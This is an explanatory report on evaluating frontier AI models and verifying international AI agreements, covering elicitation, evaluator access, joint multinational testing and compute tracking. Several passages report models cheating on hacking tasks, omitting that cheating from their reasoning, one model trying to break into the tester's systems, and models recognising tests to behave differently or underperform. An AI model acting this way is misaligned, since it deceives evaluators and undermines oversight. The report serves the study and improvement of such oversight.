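What matters most in an evaluation depends on the decision it informs. A hospital buying an AI agent needs to know how it tends to behave. A developer about to publish a model's weights should pay more attention to what the model can do and how much it could help someone cause harm, because people who download the model can often remove its safeguards.

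### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability to do it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too few attempts or too little time.

Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 60% of the time when the model has it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. A positive result raises the chance to 84%, but a negative one lowers it only to 15%. If better elicitation let the test detect the ability 95% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance to 2%. Spending money on elicitation therefore mainly makes negative results more believable.

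Even a well-run test can miss a rare success. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would expect about 30 successes.

### How tests go wrong

A test becomes saturated when the leading models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. By late 2025 models could complete many of METR's original tasks, and METR (2025) was building longer ones. Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate, because someone has to pay skilled people for days or weeks to find out how long the work takes. METR's update of November 2026 includes tasks whose human completion time METR could only estimate.

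Leaked questions can also spoil a test. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, but outsiders then can't judge whether the questions are any good.

Models may also recognise a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone programming them to. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Testers can search its written reasoning for mentions of the test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

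Every model covered in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat on some of the institute's hacking tasks, and more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

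AISI's staff review transcripts by hand, and as far as they know, undetected cheating has not inflated their published results. They warn that fast release schedules may not leave time for this review. Better test design would help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied past incidents and found eight flaws that recur in tests for agents.

A drop in detected cheating is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test. Differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. But METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To find out whether the newer model cheats less or has learned to avoid detection, a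 tester would need to know how OpenAI trained it, and few testers have that access.

### What testers can see, and who may publish

With black-box access, testers send a model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can reveal dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but that a refusal may hide what the model could do. Testing a version without safeguards largely removes that uncertainty.

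Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities a model gave to possible next words, which makes measurements less noisy. White-box access lets testers examine all of a model's internal activity and train it further, which may bring out abilities that questions alone would miss. A clean result after that work is much stronger evidence than one from questions alone. Developers have reasons to limit access, since a leaked version without safeguards would help criminals, and grey-box data can let a competitor work out a model's size.

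Testers also need time. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations of an early version of the model, made nearly seven weeks before the release.

Even complete access to a model doesn't let evaluators see how its developer supervises it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-like access, much as supervisors do in banks and nuclear plants. In a March 2026 trial, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent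 evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has promised the same access to outside evaluators.

An independent evaluator can choose its methods and publish its findings without the developer's approval. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol didn't fully meet that standard, because OpenAI reviewed the text and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR changed no conclusions, but told readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

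Deeper access can make it harder for evaluators to publish their evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models, and few of the redactions mattered to the report's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made redactions. A foreign government can read those conclusions but has to take much of the evidence behind them on trust.

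METR publishes findings that developers won't like. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

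Such findings haven't satisfied every critic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. This objection is the hardest to answer, because even a reviewer who can set friendships aside can't inspect a company without access.

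Money raises a similar problem. METR took no payment for its reviews of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but developers commission and pay for some other evaluations, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out. An evaluator that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the goal that evaluators keep their access and income whatever they find. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire evaluators.

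Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to remove sensitive details before publication. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removals affect its conclusions. They also want detailed reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government.

### What the International Network has agreed

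The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union. The United States is a member and China isn't. After meeting in San Diego in late 2025, members listed eight areas of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
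- They should publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work.
- They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use.
- They should check the quality of their results even when money is short.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Reports should include uncertainty, and test conditions should resemble real use.
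- Tests should cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

Most of this would be routine in any laboratory, but members left five more revealing questions open. They couldn't settle whether every test needs a risk model (an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm) or how flexible report templates should be. They also asked what evaluators should do first when resources are limited, what they should keep secret, and how to test a whole AI system, including its tools, instead of the model alone.

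UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since offered. France's institute would start from the decision a test is meant to inform, and begin with light testing to see whether more is worthwhile. Canada's favours as much openness as possible, except for details that would help attackers or spoil the test. Singapore's recommends realistic test environments that cover the whole system.

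In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, which has no legal force. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators define the ability they are measuring, justify their choice of tasks, run several trials and report the uncertainty. They should also keep full logs, compare automated grading with human judgement on a sample, and look for cheating and signs that a model recognises the test.

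The guidance is strictest about keeping practice questions separate from final ones. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 72 to adjust instructions and settings, and 25 only for the final score. An evaluator who uses the final questions to adjust the settings will probably overstate how well the model would do on new ones.

The Network limited the document to existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It doesn't cover how to design new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out expert assessments, uplift studies, and tests of agents, tendencies and safeguards. That excludes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's tests of cheating and safeguards. Ten governments and institutions have agreed how to run the simpler tests, but the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk still have no common rules. The members plan to address agents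 next.

### Writing rules before the science is settled

Sceptics can reasonably say that evaluation is too immature to serve as a basis for international rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how outsiders should test models, what their tests should cover or what should happen to the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities involved in AI research are becoming harder to measure.

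The same evaluator reported time horizons of 11.3 hours and 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a treaty had banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, the model would have been legal by the first figure and illegal by the second. OpenAI could have cited the first and a rival government the second.

Rules can govern how evaluations are conducted before they set pass marks. They can require developers to admit outside testers and give them a version of the system without safeguards, and require testers to keep full records, state their uncertainty and publish unwelcome results. Regulators can check all of that today. US drug regulation went through a similar stage. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that their products worked, but the Food and Drug Administration didn't define such studies in detail until 1970.

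Procedural rules of this kind would have given METR a firmer right to publish, but they would not have produced a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments would still have to decide what happens when a test result is unclear. If an unclear result counts as a pass, a developer benefits from having a model that is hard to test. If it counts as a fail, the release of a harmless model may be delayed for months because of a fault in somebody else's test. Governments could compromise by allowing release only to selected users while testers try again, but someone would need the authority to keep the release limited.

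## Getting countries to trust the same test result

When one government's testers have evaluated a model, other governments can use the work in three ways. They can run the same test themselves. They can compare the foreign results with their own, which makes sense only if differences in scores come from the models and not from the testers. Or they can accept the foreign result without retesting the model and base their own decisions on it, such as whether to let hospitals use the model.

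A country can do any of these without the others. Germany accepts French driving licences, although the two countries' tests differ, because it trusts French examiners enough. Two laboratories can also run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

The Paris Declaration commits its signatories to publishing findings in a standard format so that they can be compared, but not to acting on anyone else's findings. The closest it comes to that, in the version from the Government of the Netherlands, is a commitment to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could use that wording to adopt a foreign standard, but it doesn't have to.

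### Three institutes and one model

The International Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran its first joint test in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that is now far behind the frontier. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three tests were probably saturated even then, but this mattered little because the aim was to learn what goes wrong when several governments run the same test.

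One test, GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two details. The first was how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text. If a model ends with "she sells 9 eggs for $18", a program that takes the last number records 18, while one that takes the first records 9. The second was the limit on how much the model could write, because a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no mark. After these fixes, Singapore's score was 96.2% and Britain's was 94.8%.

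The gap on the reading test, SQuAD2.0, had a different cause. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, which shows whether a model will make one up. The institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions, and the scores came out as follows:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score | With a pass mark of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 | Fail |
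| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 | Fail |
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 | Pass |

If a treaty had required a score of 80, the same model would have been legal in one country and illegal in two. The published margins of error, 0.4 points for the British score and 0.3 for the American one, would not have revealed this problem, because they cover chance and not the choice of instructions. None of the institutes had made a mistake. The American team had measured what the model could do with carefully prepared instructions, and the British team what it did with plain ones. The British figure is more useful for assessing a public chatbot, and the American figure is better for assessing a dangerous ability, since an attacker will take the trouble to write good instructions.

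In a test for dangerous abilities, a high score is the bad result. If a score above 80 barred a model from release, the most thorough tester would be the most likely to bar it, and a developer that could choose its tester would choose the least thorough one. So countries that want to accept one another's results have to agree on how hard testers must try, as well as on the questions.

A pass mark can be hard to apply even with a single tester. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the pass mark were 80, the tester couldn't be sure the model had really passed. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 600 questions. But more questions would not have closed the 9.4-point gap between the British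 and American reading scores.

Some of these lessons went into *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that NAAIMES completed in July. Under it, evaluators should always score answers the same way when they compare models, but they can vary how they get those answers to suit the purpose of the test. They should also record which company hosted the model, because hosts sometimes run versions of the same model with materially different abilities. In practice, many evaluations still don't state precisely what they measured, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

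### Other languages, and agents

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether results hold in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes how network members produced 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past safeguards. Singapore ran two open-weight models on all of them. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

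The automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 15% for Telugu and 18.9% for Japanese, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. A government that accepts a foreign safety score for its own language therefore also accepts any grading errors in that language, unless somebody has checked the grades.

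The Network had at least become better at running the same test. For a separate set of hacking tests, members agreed on instructions and software beforehand, so they had much less work reconciling results afterwards. They also warned readers not to use the results to judge whether any model was unsafe or fit for release.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Eight countries and the European Commission took part, but the United States did not. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the Network's largest so far. One half, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real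 damage.

The test had 156 tasks in each of nine languages, or about 1,400 in total, though UK AISI's summary gives about 1,500. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and human reviewers decided whether the agent had behaved safely. One agent passed 57% of the tasks in its best language, and the other passed 35% in its best. The highest pass rates were about 99% in the earlier exercise, where models only answered questions, but the comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks. Each task was run only once, so chance alone could move a pass rate based on 156 tasks by about eight points either way.

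The judges were a bigger problem. One disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, and in the worst language the figure reached 41%. They were usually too lenient. For example, they classed as harmless a task in which the agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. If an agent really passed 46% of its tasks, the better agent's average, a judge that disagreed on 23% of tasks, always in the agent's favour, would give it a pass rate of 69%.

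People disagreed too. In the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mention reviewers who were unsure whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Better software can't settle that, because countries have different rules and customs about privacy. Testers from two countries could agree on what the agent did and still need a separate pass rate for each country.

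Britain led the other half, on hacking. In 13% to 40% of the two models' failures, the virtual machine (the simulated computer they worked on) had a fault. The models could still have solved those tasks another way, but UK AISI warns that the faults may have lowered their scores. A foreign government that saw only the scores couldn't have known whether a model lacked the skill or had a faulty machine.

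### The same scenarios in Singapore and Korea

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the simplest question, whether two competent institutes get the same answer. The Singaporean and Korean institutes ran the test jointly, and each wrote six office scenarios. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with a partner company and emails everyone a summary of their previous meeting. The agent's notes include an internal remark about suing the partner, which must not go into the partner's email.

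The institutes used the same scenarios, the same three agents, the same scoring criteria and the same AI judge. But they deliberately built their testing software separately, to see whether this would affect the findings. Each agent attempted each scenario ten times. These are the results for Singapore's six scenarios, as the percentage of runs that met every criterion:

| Agent | Correct, Singapore's software | Correct, Korea's software | Safe, Singapore's software | Safe, Korea's software | Both, Singapore's software | Both, Korea's software |
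|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3 | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| C | 50.0 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 26.7 |

A rule requiring fully correct and safe work in half of all runs would have approved Agent B in Singapore and rejected it in Korea. The results differed because Agent B was the best of the three agents at doing the job in Singapore's software and the worst in Korea's. Its safety scores were almost the same in both.

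Several differences could explain the gap. Singapore's agents talked to a simulated user directly, while Korea's had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The two countries also set different limits on run length, and Korea connected its agents to some live services where Singapore used imitations.

More encouragingly, the two institutes' shares of fully correct and safe runs on Korea's six scenarios were within five percentage points of each other for every agent. The institutes also ranked the agents in the same order on this measure in both sets of scenarios. Three agents are too few to prove much, but rankings may be more consistent between countries than scores.

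The AI judge did far better than the judges of 2025. In a sample of a tenth of the runs, it agreed with people on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. It answered narrower questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), instead of whether the agent had behaved safely overall. This suggests that testers can largely solve the problem of automatic scoring by writing better questions.

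The safety scores are harder to compare directly, though, because the institutes left out any safety check that never arose. An agent that never sends an email, for example, can't leak anything in it. For Agent A, they left out 2.1% of checks in Singapore and 12.8% in Korea, so its higher safety score in Korea may partly reflect fewer chances to go wrong.

### Taking part without being in charge

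A government will find it easier to trust a joint test if it could have challenged the result. To examine who could do that in the Network's three exercises, Adan and colleagues compiled 29 records of what each institute did in each exercise. They distinguish authority over design, such as deciding what counts as harm and how to score it, from authority over infrastructure, meaning computers, money and access to the models.

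Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three exercises. In February 2025 staff from Kenya, the only African member, checked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. By July they were doing much more, writing ten new tasks on frauds such as phishing and impersonation, translating the test, reviewing the results and helping to analyse the hacking transcripts. They also co-wrote the published reports.

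But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring.

Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants to use an agent that passed the joint test, and Kenya's institute suspects that the agent is vulnerable to a local kind of fraud. The institute could write a task to check this, as it did in 2025. As far as the public record shows, it would then have to ask another institute to run the task. It could accept or ignore the foreign result, but it couldn't easily verify it.

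National income doesn't fully explain this, since Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either. The European Commission's AI Office had the reverse role in July, running hacking tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues also caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles.

Computing power is not always the obstacle either. The paper also covers 12 African evaluation projects. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, but researchers in Barcelona did all of the analysis, even though the study ran on a single ordinary graphics card. A South African language project kept control of its own work using university computers, some rented computing power and volunteers.

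Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. This would make the results less consistent than when Singapore runs everything, and the study with Korea shows how much two sets of software can differ. But the pilot's errors were found only because three institutes had run the test separately. If Singapore had tested alone, its figure of 89.9% in mathematics might not have been corrected.

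Even the leading testing institutes depend on others for access to models. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute new models before release, and had then changed its mind. Neither company nor the administration immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is right, a request from the US government could interrupt the work of one of the world's most experienced testing bodies. Two days later, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). That could give Canada more experience of running tests, but both countries would still need the developers' cooperation.

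### How other fields accept foreign tests

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's tests or certificates. One of the closest precedents is in IT security. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which began in 1998, about 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for products such as smart cards and firewalls. The manufacturer states what its product protects against, an approved laboratory tests those claims by a common method, and a national body reviews the work and issues a certificate.

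The arrangement relies on laboratories that an outside body has accredited as competent and that follow the same published methods. It also relies on members sending experts to audit one another's certification bodies, and on each member's right to refuse a certificate in some cases, notably when it wants the product to protect classified information.

Even so, members accept less from each other than they used to. Until 2014 they recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of thoroughness. They then cut this to the second level, except for products tested against specifications that members had developed together. More thorough testing depends more on the tester's judgement, so its results are harder to trust. Frontier AI evaluations are nearer the thorough end because they involve long searches for a model's best performance.

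The arrangement also divides its members into countries that issue certificates and countries that only accept them. Kenya's position in the Network's exercises is roughly that of the second group, except that countries in the IT scheme take on that role knowingly and can later apply to issue certificates.

The United States and the European Union recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself which medicines to approve and can send its own inspectors to a factory. Even this limited trust was slow to build. They signed a first agreement in 1998 but never fully carried it out. They revised it in 2017, and the American regulator did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all the EU's members until July 2019.

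The right to refuse another country's test result is more useful to a country with its own experts. Aviation regulators normally rely heavily on checks by the authority in the manufacturer's home country. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. The American regulator cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The European regulator, which had enough engineers to carry out its own review, waited until January 2021.

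### What AI testing would need

Only parts of this system exist for AI. The Network's members have no common scheme for accrediting testers, and it would be hard to create one now because accreditors need settled methods to check laboratories against. Members have tested AI agents together, but they have not agreed on a method for doing so, and their shared guidance does not cover agents.

Audits are informal. In the pilot, the institutes showed one another their code and logs as colleagues, but none had a right to demand another's. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure, with a summary for the public and more sensitive detail for trusted governments. This would allow an audit that takes little work. If an institute has misjudged 5% of its transcripts, a foreign expert who rereads 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The expert would need access only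 to the records, not the model, although a developer might object to sharing those too.

Countries have a right to refuse a foreign test result, since none has promised to accept one. But a government without testers or access to models must either trust the foreign institute or turn away a useful product for no particular reason.

A smart card's certificate covers one version, which the manufacturer may sell for years. AI models keep changing after release, so an agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test. Certificates would be out of date almost at once if every change required one, but with no retesting a developer could get a less dangerous early version approved and then replace it with a more dangerous one.

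If every country accepted the same certificate, developers would also have a reason to go to the most lenient institute. *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* lists such races to the bottom among the problems of AI testing and proposes an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators. A consortium could assign testers itself, so that developers couldn't choose their own. But because developers would be members, it would have to keep them out of decisions about their own models.

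Governments could start more modestly, following the example of the medicines agreement, by accepting one another's records of what a model did in a test while still deciding for themselves what to allow. Korea could apply its own privacy rules and pass mark to Singapore's transcripts of the office scenarios, and developers would have to repeat fewer tests. For this to work, both countries would have to trust that the transcripts were complete and came from the model the developer was actually selling.

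If the Network ran such a scheme, China would be outside it, as it is outside the Common Criteria arrangement.

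## Knowing whether others keep an agreement

Trusting another country's test records is one case of the wider problem of knowing whether others do what they say. Governments have three ways of dealing with it. Under transparency, a company or state says what it is doing, for example by publishing a safety framework. Under incident reporting, it says what went wrong. Verification lets others check whether these statements are true.

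How much checking an agreement needs depends on what an honest party would lose if its partner lied. Countries that adopt a common format for test results would lose little, so transparency is enough. Countries that promise to warn one another about runaway agents need incident reports. An agreement to limit AI needs verification because states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

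Three promises show how much the difficulty varies:

- **Notice:** no training run above a stated size without telling the other parties.
- **Testing:** no release of a model before agreed tests.
- **Use:** no use of a model for a forbidden purpose, such as secret propaganda abroad.

### Four ways to cheat

A country that wants to cheat can lie about what its chips did, or describe the work truthfully and hope nobody notices that the work broke a rule. It can do extra work in a data centre that others know about, or build a secret one. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch, so a verification scheme is only about as good as its weakest part.

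They propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle expose all four kinds of cheating, so the scheme could still work if one failed. Governments could start using the layers that rely on people fairly soon. Until researchers make much more progress, the technical layers will probably have gaps that a determined state could exploit.

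All this applies to work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for months. The layers may miss anything much smaller.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

The notice promise is the easiest to check from outside because a very large training run needs many chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, follow it to a declared data centre, and later check that a random sample is still there. This is feasible because few companies control the supply. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

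Chips already in use are harder to trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss around a million. Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an analysis that found trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. At roughly $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, that would be about 75,000 chips.

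Investigators can also look for data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on building permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. New Carlisle's capacity is therefore probably between 740 and 1,450 MW. That range is too wide to check exactly how much computing a company has done, but a site this large would be hard to overlook.

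Suppose the owners had wanted to hide the same capacity by spreading it over smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests what an outsider would see:

| Power of each site | Sites needed to match New Carlisle | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1,037 MW | 1 | A huge campus with a city's electricity demand |
| 10 MW | About 100 | Large cooling towers beside an oddly small building |
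| 1 MW | About 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 0.1 MW | About 10,000 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The evidence that sites below 10 MW are much harder to detect is thin. It comes largely from one program that recognises data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of these sites weren't trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

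Electrical power is also becoming a weaker clue to a site's computing capacity as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), the Omaha site has 237 MW and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Epoch AI expects it to have 395 MW and the equivalent of 904,000 H100s by 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would hold the equivalent of about 8,400 H100s today and 23,000 in 2028.

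A developer could even train one model across many small sites that exchange updates over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that keeps every site below the equivalent of 16 H100s, the lowest threshold anyone has proposed for requiring a site to be registered. With up to two years for training, 101 such sites could match the computing used to train GPT-4, with hardware worth about $91 million. Because each site has little memory, the model would be smaller than ideal, and about as good as an ideally sized model trained with a little over a third as much computing.

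Nobody has done this on such a scale. The largest real run of this kind that Rahman cites used about 44 times less computing than GPT-4. Epoch AI found in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that scattered training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but didn't expect it to catch up this decade.

Monitoring internet traffic wouldn't help much to detect training spread across many sites, because each site could manage with a slower connection than the average American home has. Rahman has more confidence in tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. Training across many sites takes more chips than training in one place, so a developer would find it hard to do if every chip purchase left a record.

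### Why a limit on computing power ages

Several laws use the number of calculations in training to decide which models need special attention. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> and California's is 10<sup>26</sup>. The number is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But the same number of calculations produces a better model every year.

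Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues put the figure for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, half the EU's threshold, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. Yet gpt-oss-120b scores higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

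Rahman cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, or to one twenty-seventh after three years. Chips also provide about 37% more computing per dollar each year, so matching the result of a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.4 million in three years.

Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. A limit that covers only the frontier today will soon cover many ordinary models too, so governments have to keep raising it if they want to single out the frontier. To stop a particular dangerous ability, they have to keep lowering the limit instead, which brings in ever smaller sites until inspectors can't find them. Baker and colleagues conclude that limits on computing can't permanently prevent a given ability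 from spreading, but can give countries time to prepare defences.

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom currently have no independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

### Checking what the chips did

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so an owner could disguise a secret training run as ordinary customer use. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to evade detection.

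*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access to data centres. But according to a proposal for an AI inspectorate published by Uppsala University (2026), countries tend not to request a formal challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. Under the proposal, unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation.

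An inspector who walks past a rack of chips still can't see what they are calculating. For that, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world. Together with the checks in Cankaya (2026), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, it would work like this:

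1. Guards and sensors make sure that all data entering or leaving the building passes through the device.
2. The device turns each piece of data into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the data. It sends only the hashes to the inspecting country, and the owner can watch the line to confirm that nothing else gets out.
3. The owner keeps the original data and declares what work they came from.
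4. The inspecting country later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to put the matching data into a sealed computing facility.
5. Computers there repeat the work, check that the results match, and release only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as "match" or "no match".

If an owner misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, because each can bring its own computers to the sealed facility and compare results.

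The device would catch the results of secret work on their way out, but not the work itself. An owner could still carry a finished model out on a hard drive if the guards missed it. AI systems also don't always give the same output twice, which leaves some room to hide information in the differences. The device would also be no help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

Power meters offer a cruder check. If a site uses more electricity than its declared work requires, its owner has to explain the difference. But a 5% error at the New Carlisle data centre would be about 52 MW, as much as five secret 10 MW sites would use. Someone breaking the agreement might find it easier to hide extra computing within the margin of error at a known data centre than to build a secret one.

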